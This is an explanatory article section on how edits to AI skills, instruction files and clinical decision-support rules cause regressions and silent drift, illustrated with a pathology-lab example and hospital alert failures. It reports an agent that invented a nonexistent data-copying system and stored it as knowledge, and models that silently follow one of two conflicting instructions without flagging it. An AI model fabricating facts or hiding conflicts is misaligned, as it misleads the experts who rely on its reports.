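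Five researchers who study how people read charts used Seedentia one after another. For each of three papers, it suggested research questions, which the researchers rated and then edited. Their changes produced 46 stored statements. One researcher added a mention of low-vision users, which became a statement about the importance of accessibility. An expert might not think to put this in an instruction.

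When another person deleted the word "granularity" from a question, Seedentia inferred a general preference for "more concise and direct language", even though the model's instructions were to ignore minor rewording. The inference might have been right, but the person might equally have thought the word inaccurate, or irrelevant to that paper.

The first participant rated the suggestions 2.89 out of 5 on average and the fourth 4.11, which might mean that Seedentia was learning. But there was no control group, and people differ in how generously they rate. The amount of editing didn't fall steadily. The third participant made the most changes, even though Seedentia had already stored 22 statements from the first two. Wolter and colleagues suggest that better drafts encouraged deeper improvements. The third participant may also have had different preferences from the first two.

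Learning the wrong lesson from an edit could be serious in a laboratory. Suppose a pathologist deletes "treat urgently" from a draft comment because they have just telephoned the ward. The software records only the deletion, so it might infer that the laboratory prefers calmer wording and leave the warning out of later reports, including those of patients whose doctors nobody has called. The pathologist did not mean to teach the system anything, and would be unlikely to find the lesson in a system like Seedentia, where stored knowledge is "largely invisible to end users".

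### Saved effort and wrong lessons

The case for inferring lessons is that experts have little time and already correct drafts as part of their work. In RAID's drug test, each correction that spread affected about 17 entries on average. If checking and rewriting an entry took a minute, spreading all the corrections automatically would save more than 40 hours. Much of that saving is lost if the expert has to read every proposed rewrite, as the four experts at Bosch found.

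Having the agent ask direct questions takes more of the expert's time but requires less guessing. *Demand-Driven Context* (Navakoti and Navakoti, 2026) proposes a method in which an agent attempts a real problem, fails, and lists what it would need to know. An expert answers, and the agent saves the answers as short text files about systems, terms and procedures, then tries the problem again. In an invented example about a retailer's orders, nine problems produced 46 files in 270 minutes, or about six minutes each. The last three problems needed no retries.

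Even here, the agent learned something false. In the sixth problem, customers saw their orders marked as out of stock when the goods were available. The expert asked questions to help find the cause, and the agent treated them as confirmed facts. It invented a system for copying data, wrote a file describing it and rated its confidence 3 out of 5. The real cause was that someone had run a setup program meant for China on the European system. The expert had to order the deletion of two invented files. If the expert had checked only the agent's next answer and not the files, the invented system could have misled the agent on later problems.

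The amount of checking should therefore depend on how far a lesson will spread and how much harm it could do. A wrong guess about one user's comma preferences can stay until the user complains. If a lesson could change every potassium comment, an expert should first read it, written as a plain sentence, and the names of the affected entries. This usually takes seconds. A pathologist would immediately reject "The laboratory prefers not to describe results as urgent" and would know to stop the edit if isotretinoin appeared in a list of changes to tretinoin.

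## How a correct-looking edit introduces errors

Many harmful edits are hard to recognise because the text reads well and the case that prompted the edit now gets the correct result. The errors in this table are present as soon as the expert saves the edit, but it may be some time before a case exposes them.

| Cause | Example | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| The expert is wrong | A pathologist sets the fasting glucose that suggests diabetes at 7.8 mmol/L, a limit learned as a student. Guidelines lowered it to 7.0 in the late 1990s. | The system agrees with the rule's author but not with the guideline or other experts |
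| The expert leaves out a condition | "If haemoglobin is below 130 g/L, comment 'Anaemia'." The pathologist was thinking of men, and the limit for most women is 120. | Mistakes cluster in one group of patients |
| The edit reaches too far | A hospital ward wants shorter comments. The new instruction also shortens the comments for family doctors, who need the explanation. | Answers change that nobody meant to change |
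| The edit doesn't reach far enough | The pathologist corrects the glucose limit for hospital patients, but a separate rule for family doctors' patients still has the old one. | A corrected mistake comes back in a slightly different case |
| The edit conflicts with other knowledge | A new instruction is to telephone the ward about any potassium above 6.5. An older one is never to telephone a result from a suspect sample. | One instruction seems to have no effect, or the answer depends on the wording of the request |

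These causes overlap. The haemoglobin rule also applies too broadly, since it covers women, but the pathologist has to fix it by adding a condition. The instruction about short comments is fine as written and only needs to move to a place that other reports don't use.

### Mistaken and incomplete knowledge

A mistaken belief can pass every check if the expert who entered it also judges the results, as in the tests of Disciple. A language model could in principle flag the mistake, since its training text includes medical guidelines, but *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) suggests that models often defer to experts. Five models answered questions, then answered again after seeing a disagreement labelled as an expert's. Their accuracy fell from 87% to 79% in medicine, from 86% to 77% in law and from 86% to 83% in science. Four other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, lost only three to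 five percentage points. An expert's stored instruction probably influences a model at least as much as a passing disagreement does.

Experts also leave out conditions that seem too obvious to mention. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts scored business proposals and later described their criteria. The researchers then edited a small Llama model's weights to imitate each expert. For seven of the nine, adding the expert's stated criteria to the edit made the model's scores match the real ones less often. For one expert, the match fell from 32% to 18%. The descriptions may have left out much of what the experts considered, or justified the scores after the fact. Weight editing is also an unreliable way to install this kind of knowledge, which may partly explain the drop.

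### Good advice in the wrong place

An edit that suits the work that prompted it can still cause errors in other work. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) refined two versions of a skill for handling PDF documents, one for project managers and one for data scientists. Each version raised success on its own group's tasks, by 11.7 percentage points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists. When the researchers swapped the versions, success fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly wanted summaries of documents, while data scientists wanted to extract data from them.

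Skills can also fail because they don't state their limits. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that people had selected for 87 tasks, and agents did worse with the skills than without them on 13 tasks. The skills typically gave one correct procedure without explaining when it was unnecessary or offering a simpler alternative. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so some of the 13 declines may be due to chance.

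Software that spreads a correction automatically can apply it too widely, as happened with RAID's false matches. Without such software, the usual problem is that the editor misses a copy of the old knowledge, such as the second glucose rule in the table.

### Tasks that skills broke

Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, counted how many tasks an agent newly solved and how many it newly failed when it received skills. The tasks were 94 questions about US Treasury financial documents and 392 spreadsheet problems from an Excel forum. They tested three combinations of model and agent software: MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenCode, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each combination attempted every task once without skills and once with each of three sets of skills, for a total of 5,832 runs.

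Three skill-writing programs, not experts, produced these skills from recurring mistakes in the runs without skills. The agents then attempted the same tasks again, which should have favoured the skills.

With skills, the agents solved 553 tasks that they had failed without them, and failed 324 that they had solved. The losses cancelled 59% of the gains. These totals count a task once for each combination and set of skills in which its result changed. Each of the 18 comparisons included between 2 and 41 losses. In one comparison, 45 gains and 41 losses raised the success rate by only one percentage point, from 63.3% to 64.3%.

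Tank and Nama identify three causes of the losses. One is that a skill's description can change an answer even if the agent never opens the skill, because the description is always in the model's input. On a question about a moving average of a customs duty rate, Claude correctly answered 37.7% without skills but answered 38.8% with each of the three sets, even though it opened no skills in these runs. The descriptions contained words such as "revised" and "customs", which may have steered it towards a revised figure.

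Another cause, the most common on the Treasury questions, is that a skill's procedure overrides the agent's reading of its inputs. One question asked for the difference in public works spending between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the MiniMax agent found the figures 549 and 407 and gave the right answer, 142. With skills, it followed a procedure for navigating the documents, took 949 as the first figure, and correctly subtracted 407 to get the wrong answer, 542.

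The procedure can also lead the agent to skip a check it would otherwise make. The answer to one question had to be an absolute percentage change, which can't be negative. An agent answered 4.815 without skills but −4.816 with them, though it could have seen the mistake by comparing its answer with the question. However, Tank and Nama classified this case as a misread input, and their evidence for skipped checks is thin. They attributed 59 of the 81 regressions on the Treasury questions to misread inputs, 14 to descriptions, 3 to a mixture of misread inputs and missing checks, and none to a missing check alone.

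The spreadsheet regressions were harder to explain. Tank and Nama could not assign a cause to 95 of the 243. Another 32 were counted as regressions only because the marking software couldn't calculate the agent's correct formulas.

Each condition ran only once per task, and agents don't always get the same result twice. If an agent solves a task 70% of the time, then in two identical runs it would succeed and then fail 21% of the time, and fail and then succeed another 21% of the time. Some of the 324 losses and 553 gains would therefore have appeared without any added skills. Tank and Nama didn't repeat the runs without skills, so the share is unknown. Chance should add about equally to both totals, so the net gain of 229 is more trustworthy than either. Even so, only three of the 18 net gains were statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons.

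The causes are also less certain than the counts. One author assigned them by reading records of the runs, and nobody tested them. A test could have removed "revised" from the descriptions and repeated the runs, for instance. The explanation for the customs question is fairly persuasive because the same wrong answer appeared three times. Most of the other cases could have more than one explanation.

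The study suggests that experts writing a skill spend fewer words on the procedure and more on which inputs to use and how to check the result. In the potassium skill, the expert might state which earlier results to compare and what would make the final comment implausible.

### Skills written by people and by models

An expert might write better skills than these programs did. In *SkillsBench*, skills that people selected raised average success from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software. On three combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills before starting the task. Success then fell 8 to 12 points below the level without skills, while the selected skills raised it by 18 to 25 points. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and some of those skills contained errors stated with confidence.

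This comparison is biased in favour of the selected skills because the organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Contributors could also take skills from public collections, so people had selected the skills but hadn't necessarily written them.

Belikova and colleagues found nearly the opposite on 382 workplace tasks, where model-written skills often beat handcrafted ones. GPT-5.4 completed 42% of the data science tasks without a skill, 47% with a handcrafted one and 55% with a model-written one. The skills went straight into the model's input, so the agent didn't have to find them. The researchers had also adapted the handcrafted skills from public sources instead of having a specialist write them for the job.

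Other studies found effects close to zero. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) found no reliable benefit from model-written skills in 7,560 runs on data science tasks, and irrelevant text formatted like a skill did about as well. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) reports small gains for some models and slight losses for others. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested files of project notes that coding agents read before they start work. Developer-written notes helped slightly and model-written ones hurt slightly, but neither effect was statistically significant. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no clear effect in 288 runs, because the agents mostly failed for lack of programming ability, not project knowledge.

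These results make more sense if who wrote the text matters less than whether it adds information the model lacks. In *SkillsBench*, skills helped most in natural science, by 29 points, and much less in software engineering, by 12, where models were trained on far more text. A pathologist has an advantage over a model when writing about things that few public documents contain, such as how the laboratory's own analyser tends to go wrong, but probably has none when writing a general introduction to potassium.

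### Too many instructions

Repeated corrections lengthen a set of instructions, and long instructions work less well. Li and colleagues found that compact and standard-length skills raised success by about 20 points, while comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7 points.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as required words and a set number of paragraphs. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. With 80 rules, each of the five models followed every rule in less than 2% of its essays.

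This is less serious than it sounds, because a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, with independent failures, would still follow all 80 rules in fewer than 2% of its answers. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) also found that models followed single instructions fairly well but were less successful at following all of them together. Eliav's rules all applied to every essay, whereas only a minority of a laboratory's instructions apply to any one report.

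Realistic instructions are still difficult for AI models to follow. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research, describes two tests from 2025. In AgentIF, which uses instructions from real agent applications, the best model followed all parts of the instructions in fewer than 30% of cases. In IFScale, the best of 20 models followed 68% of 500 simultaneous instructions, and models' errors at such high numbers were mostly omissions. In a laboratory, an old instruction might therefore stop working after someone adds an unrelated one, and that person would have no reason to check the old one.

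### Contradictory instructions

Suppose the pathologist adds a correction at the end of a file and forgets to delete the sentence it replaces. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, such as different ways of writing the same name. When two of these instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. The model would therefore usually follow the pathologist's old sentence, and the correction would seem to do nothing. When the instructions were in separate messages, the share was only 23% to 63%, so moving a sentence could change which one the model follows.

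The models almost never mentioned the conflict. A keyword search found a mention of it, or hedging about it, in at most 2.9% of these replies.

Models can often recognise a contradiction if someone asks about it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-size models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. The models recognised the conflict 72% of the time when asked directly whether they could satisfy both roles, but stated it in only 22% of their answers when carrying out tasks in those roles. An expert can therefore catch some contradictions with little effort by asking the model whether a new instruction conflicts with the existing ones.

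A careless edit usually creates only one conflict, and a single conflict may be the easiest to miss. According to *ConInstruct* (2025), the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed awareness of the conflicts in 32% of its responses when instructions contained one or two, and in 64% when they contained five or six.

### Several experts and one knowledge base

Contradictions are more likely when several experts edit the same knowledge base, because they may disagree about what is correct. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is essentially none. The paper attributes the low agreement to differences of principle about what makes a good response, which further training in the rating scheme would not remove. However, the psychiatrists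 were rating answers rather than editing a knowledge base, and experts would probably agree more on some other subjects, such as pathologists on potassium.

When experts disagree, the effect depends on how the system stores knowledge. In a shared document, the latest edit stands until a colleague changes the text back. In a list of instructions, both views may remain, and the model follows one without mentioning the other. With ripple-down rules, each expert adds exceptions for the cases they see, so two similar patients may get comments that reflect different experts' opinions.

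Some experts disagree because a rule is missing a condition. A kidney specialist might accept a potassium of 5.8 in a dialysis patient, while a family doctor would want to repeat the test in someone who is usually healthy. Both are right about their own patients, so the rule needs a condition for dialysis rather than a compromise limit, which would suit neither group. If the experts disagree about the same patient, an extra condition won't help and someone has to choose between their views.

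### Standards that shift during review

Even one expert working alone may not apply the same standard throughout. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people changed their criteria while grading a language model's answers. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers and reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any list of names that included a word that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to accept lists that were mostly proper nouns. These participants were programmers, but *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed similar shifts among domain experts.

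Some of this is learning, since nobody can list every possible fault in advance. But the change to the rule on proper nouns looks more like lowering the standard to fit what the system produces. Similarly, a pathologist who at first rejects every comment that lacks a reason for the repeat sample might start accepting them after reading fifty.

Judgements can also change between sessions. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two sets of ratings were only moderately consistent, at 0.59 on a similar scale from 0 to 1. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. When the team tuned an idea-generating system to the first ratings, the system's apparent improvement disappeared once they allowed for this shift.

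Research ideas are harder to judge than blood results, but a similar problem could affect a knowledge base. If a pathologist's standard changes between March and June, the rules they wrote in those months may contradict each other. Regrading a few of the March answers in June would help show whether the system or the standard has changed.

### When a net gain is not enough

It can be reasonable to accept some regressions for a net gain. Every set of skills in Tank and Nama's tests broke at least one task, so a rule against any regressions would have rejected them all, including one that raised Claude's success on spreadsheets from 70% to 82%. Some methods limit regressions instead. Tank and Nama describe one called GRASP, which accepts a new skill only if the regressions it causes on a separate set of tasks stay within a set limit.

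The reply works when mistakes are about equally harmful and someone is likely to notice them, but not when the broken cases are the dangerous ones. Suppose the new contamination rule spares 40 patients an unnecessary trip to hospital and gives the wrong comment for two patients with kidney failure whose potassium really is high. The net gain is 38 correct comments, and a budget of two regressions would let the rule through. But a very high potassium can stop the heart, and those two patients' doctors would be waiting for a second sample.

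The laboratory therefore has to consider which cases an edit breaks as well as how many. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* distinguished criteria that can acceptably fail sometimes from those that "must absolutely pass". Recognizing a true high potassium in a patient with kidney failure belongs in the second group, however many contaminated samples the new rule catches.

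## How behaviour changes without anyone noticing

Silent drift is a change in a system's behaviour that its owners do not learn about from any error message, report or review. Some errors are found quickly because a doctor calls the laboratory about an odd comment, but others never reach anyone who could fix them.

A system's behaviour can change unnoticed in three ways. Someone may make an edit and never see its effect, for instance because they opened the wrong rule. The knowledge may stay the same while something it depends on changes, as when a new analyser reports potassium under a different code and the contamination rule no longer finds it. Or many edits may each do too little harm for any single check to catch.

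The best-documented cases come from hospitals, where record systems use rules to remind doctors about tests and treatments. These systems log every alert, so researchers can count them years later.

### The lead-screening alert

Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for young children. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a rule suggested a test for any child aged 23 to 29 months with no lead result from the previous six months. In 2009 the alerts slowed abruptly and then stopped, and in 2011 they started again. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four worked throughout. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found the gap afterwards by graphing all 201 active alerts (*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*).

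The hospital's knowledge engineers had to write down every change to a rule, with the reason, in a separate database. It had no entry for this rule since 2006. In the system's source code, the researchers then came across a little-known audit log, an automatic record of changes. It showed several edits around the times when the alerts stopped and restarted, but a fault in the logging software made it impossible to work out their order or dates. The researchers finally got the answer from old backup tapes, which held copies of the rule from different times:

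```
IF    the child is 23 to 29 months old
AND   there is no lead result from the past 6 months
AND   sex is [no value chosen]               <- added, always false
AND   smoking status is [no value chosen]    <- added, always false
THEN  suggest a lead test
```

Someone had added the two extra conditions, apparently by accident, without setting their values. The software treated conditions without values as false, so the rule could not apply to any child. Someone later removed the conditions, and nobody recorded either change.

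Wright and colleagues estimated that 176,708 alerts failed to appear over 850 days, or about 208 a day. They fitted a trend to the days when the alert worked, allowing for weekends, and compared it with the actual counts. The number of children affected is much lower, because the same alert can appear several times during one visit. Some doctors would also have ordered the test without a reminder, so the count doesn't measure how many children missed the test.

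The engineer may have meant to edit a different rule. If so, any testing would have focused on that rule, and the hospital did not routinely retest rules that nobody meant to change. These were trained specialists with a procedure for recording their work, so there is little reason to expect a busy pathologist to make fewer slips.

Even an intended edit can have an effect that nobody looks for. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) describes an alert at a hospital in Portland, Oregon, for heart patients who weren't taking a drug to prevent blood clots. In October 2010 staff lengthened the list of drugs that would satisfy the rule, which should have made the alert rarer. Instead, it immediately began appearing at least twice as often. When the researchers asked years later, the pharmacy specialists involved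 couldn't explain why. A language model that rewrites a whole guidance file can also change behaviour unnoticed by dropping a sentence.

### When the rule stays the same

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, commonly disturbs the thyroid. Another rule at Brigham and Women's suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken it for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. The rule recognised the drug by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule.

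Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but the rule wouldn't have covered them in their first year on the drug anyway. The fault therefore had no visible effect for a year. The alerts then declined slowly, as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new one took their place.

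One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February 2013 while demonstrating the system to outsiders. The alert chosen as an example failed to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed it the next day. Wright and colleagues estimate that the alert should have appeared 33,293 times while the fault lasted, but it appeared 23,519 times, so 9,774 alerts (29%) were missing. Rerunning old cases might not have revealed the problem, because patient records stored before November 2009 would have contained code 40 and the rule would have worked.

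A list can also change without anyone editing it. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert for smokers who weren't taking a drug to help them quit. The organisation had defined those drugs by their ingredients, including varenicline, which at the time came only as a tablet. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, the software automatically counted it as a treatment for smoking, and smokers who used it for their eyes no longer triggered the alert. One of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checked.

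Sometimes a setting becomes wrong only because the season changes. Staff at the Portland hospital switched off a flu vaccination alert at the end of each winter, and in two of the five seasons that Kassakian and colleagues examined, they forgot to switch it on again.

### Why missing outputs are harder to notice

The 2016 paper on Brigham and Women's describes four faults. The two that removed alerts lasted far longer than the two that added them:

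| Fault | What doctors saw | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental conditions in the lead rule | No alert | 850 days | Graphs drawn afterwards |
| Outdated code for amiodarone | Slowly declining alerts | Over three years | A chance demonstration |
| Error in a software upgrade | Three times the usual number of alerts | A few days | Many users complained at once |
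| Failure of a service that classifies drugs | Advice to start a type of drug that many patients already took | 19 days | Users complained almost immediately |

After the upgrade, the system recommended mammograms for a healthy two-month-old boy, an error any doctor would notice. A missing alert is harder to notice because the doctor has to know that it was due, and a doctor who remembers the test may not need the alert. Each doctor also sees only a few of the affected patients, so a drop in alerts that is obvious on a graph for the whole hospital may seem like normal variation to each of them. Staff who are tired of constant alerts may even welcome the drop.

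Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, give a more extreme example. A hospital used an outside service to judge whether the scans that doctors ordered were appropriate. For four days the service's replies didn't arrive, and an alert that normally appeared over 1,000 times a day stopped appearing. Nobody complained, and the hospital found out only because it automatically monitored the number of alerts.

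If the pathologist's contamination rule stopped working, reports on contaminated samples would go out without a comment about contamination, just like reports on sound samples. A doctor wouldn't be expecting a comment, so they would have no reason to ask about it.

### How often hospitals find such faults

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 experienced them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, while only nine mentioned ongoing tests. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

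The survey can't show how common malfunctions are across hospitals. The researchers sent it to a professional mailing list, and people who had experienced problems may have been more likely to reply. On the other hand, nobody could report a malfunction their hospital hadn't found.

The later study by Wright and colleagues collected 68 cases from 14 US healthcare organisations. Fourteen of the cases came from errors in building a correctly designed rule, and 11 from errors in the design itself. Another 30 involved new codes, unexpected values, faults in the record software or failures of outside services, all of which can break a rule that nobody has edited. For example, a rule that needs a number for potassium may receive the words "specimen hemolyzed", meaning that blood cells in the sample have burst.

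Of the 68 rules, 37 had been faulty from the day they went into use, and the other 31 had worked at first. Users reported 37 of the faults, and testing found only five. False alerts outnumbered missing ones by 33 to 18, but this probably reflects which faults people notice more than which are more common.

The Portland study gives a better idea of what users miss, because the researchers examined the history of all 226 locally managed alerts still in use. They found 21 suspicious patterns over five years. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and the researchers couldn't determine the cause of the other nine. Neither the hospital's analysts nor its users had noticed any of the four malfunctions. Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts would find one or two malfunctions a year. The true rate could be higher, since this method detects only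 faults that visibly change the number of alerts.

Much less is known about the harm. A 2024 review found 130 malfunctions described in 28 articles, but only 29 of the descriptions mentioned a possible effect on patients. Most of the detailed cases are about ten years old, but the causes haven't gone away. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* still lists changes in medical recommendations, working practices, software and hospital policy among them.

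### Changes to the model behind an agent

A language-model agent depends on even more things that its owner doesn't control. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a new model, a revised prompt or an updated document collection can each change a product's behaviour without any visible change to its own code. The pathologist's instruction to check the calcium might work well with one version of a model and less well with the next.

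The owner may not know that the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model companies tell their customers. Companies often offer a model under a general name, which they can later switch to a newer version. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to.

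A model name that includes a date is meant to always refer to the same version, but only five companies documented a name that customers could rely on to do so. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the company's published safety tests. For chatbots, as opposed to the models that programs connect to, no company disclosed the exact version in use. The study measured what companies disclosed, so it doesn't show how often behaviour changes.

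Direct evidence on behaviour is patchier. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An older study found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

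Even a model with a date in its name may change without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running the same experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The measured effect had an average strength of 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper presents a silent update as the only plausible explanation. But this is a single case, and an undetected fault in the experiment could also produce exactly zero.

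Smaller changes are hard to tell from chance variation. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that a silent change in the company's systems may be the cause, but a language model can easily write different code on two occasions without such a change. The 2023 comparison of GPT versions also measured how often a version gave a different answer when asked the same thing again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. If the laboratory's agent changed 3% of its comments overnight, one rerun of the old cases could not show whether the model had changed.

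### Changes to the software around the model

The software that assembles the model's input and runs its tools changes much faster than the model. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, four leading open-source coding agents averaged between 10 and 18 releases a week, and most such agents update automatically or press users to update them.

The researchers kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of one agent, Qwen Code, on the same 50 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend. Some of this variation is chance, since each release attempted each task only twice. Token use rose more clearly, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. One release, which came out a day after its predecessor, passed the project's tests but used 52% more tokens to solve the same share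 of tasks.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an unusually detailed account of how such changes can escape their makers. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code had become worse. The company traced the complaints to three changes in its own software:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce waiting times. Users found the agent less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
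- On 26 March it released an update to clear the model's earlier reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. Because of a bug, the software then cleared it on every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool uses to 25. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

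The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Weeks of internal testing had found no regressions from the length instruction. The company found a 3% drop on one test only after it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests. The length instruction closely resembles the hospital ward's request for shorter comments, and an expert could easily write one like it.

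The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Users noticed and complained, but Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and its own staff and tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. A laboratory whose agent serves a few dozen doctors would get far fewer complaints and might dismiss them as bad luck.

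### Many small losses

Suppose the laboratory tests each edit by comparing the new version with the previous one, and accepts it if no more than 1% of the cases that were correct become wrong. Each edit breaks 0.5% of the cases that are still correct, so every edit passes. The losses build up like compound interest:

```
share of the original correct cases still correct after n edits = 0.995^n
```

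| Number of edits | Share still correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 95.1% |
| 25 | 88.2% |
| 50 | 77.8% |

After 50 edits, the system gets about 78% of those cases right, even though it passed every comparison with the previous version. With the same 1% limit, a comparison with the original version would have failed at the third edit.

The calculation assumes that every edit does equal damage and that no later edit repairs it. In practice, many edits do no harm. Edits also fix other cases, so the system's overall accuracy could stay level or even rise while it loses cases it used to handle correctly. But fifty edits is not many. The laboratory that used RippleDown for 29 months added about 550 rules a month.

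A similar problem occurs in drug trials, where researchers call it bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that is much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

They judged each version on two measures. For a contamination test, these would be the share of contaminated samples it catches and the share of sound samples it leaves alone. A new version was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. In one simulation, each version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures taking turns. Starting from 90% on both, the first four updates would go like this:

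| Version | Contaminated samples caught | Sound samples left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| Update 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| Update 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| Update 3 | 86.25% | 90% |
| Update 4 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the one before, but after every two updates, both measures are 1.25 points lower. After 20 updates, both would be at 77.5%. In the simulation, comparing each version only with the last approved one consistently allowed this decline, while comparing it with every earlier approved version limited the decline.

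Feng and colleagues designed that simulation to provoke bio-creep. In a more realistic one, versions improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and better. Comparing each new version with the last one gave the best average performance, because that test was easier to pass. Comparing only with the original did worst, because once the system had improved, a new version could lose most of that improvement and still look acceptable.

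*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift in language-model systems as the share of requests for which two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the request to a person. If the laboratory reran 1,000 stored requests and the type of outcome changed for 12 of them, the drift would be 1.2%, and a pathologist could read those 12. The measure would miss a change from "treat urgently" to "repeat the sample", because both are answers.

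## Testing an edit before it is used

A laboratory can test its own edits before they affect patients, even though it can't prevent every change in the software it depends on. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, so that experts don't spend time on simple mistakes.

### Checks that need no cases

A program can find some mistakes just by comparing the rules with each other. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described an early program of this kind in 1982. It checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. Later programs looked for more kinds of problem. These are the main ones, with invented laboratory rules:

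| Problem | Two rules | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | "If potassium is above 6.5, comment 'Treat urgently'." "If potassium is above 6.0 and calcium is low, comment 'Do not treat before a repeat sample'." | A patient with a potassium of 7 and a low calcium gets both comments |
| Redundancy | "If the patient fasted and glucose is at least 7.0, comment 'Suggests diabetes'." "If glucose is at least 7.0 and the patient fasted, comment 'Suggests diabetes'." | None, until someone corrects one copy and misses the other |
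| One rule covers another | "If haemoglobin is below 120, comment 'Anaemia'." "If haemoglobin is below 120 and the patient is a woman, comment 'Anaemia'." | The second rule adds nothing. Perhaps the first was meant for men, with a limit of 130 |
| Circularity | "If the sample is suspect, request a repeat." "If there is a request for a repeat, mark the sample as suspect." | Each rule waits for the other, or the software runs them in an endless loop |
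| A condition no case can satisfy | "If the tube contains EDTA, mark the sample 'unsuitable'." "If the sample is marked 'not suitable', withhold the potassium." | The second rule never applies, because no rule produces that exact wording |

Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, call such findings anomalies, meaning symptoms of probable errors that a person still has to examine. Some anomalies are harmless or deliberate. Suwa and colleagues considered only conflict, one of their three types of inconsistency, certain to be an error. But whether a conflict is an error depends on how the software chooses between rules. In ripple-down rules, an exception is meant to contradict the rule above it, so a checker that ignored this structure would report most corrections as conflicts.

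An expert also has to tell the checker which statements can't be true together. Without that information, the checker can't detect that "Treat urgently" conflicts with "Do not treat before a repeat sample", because it processes them only as different pieces of text.

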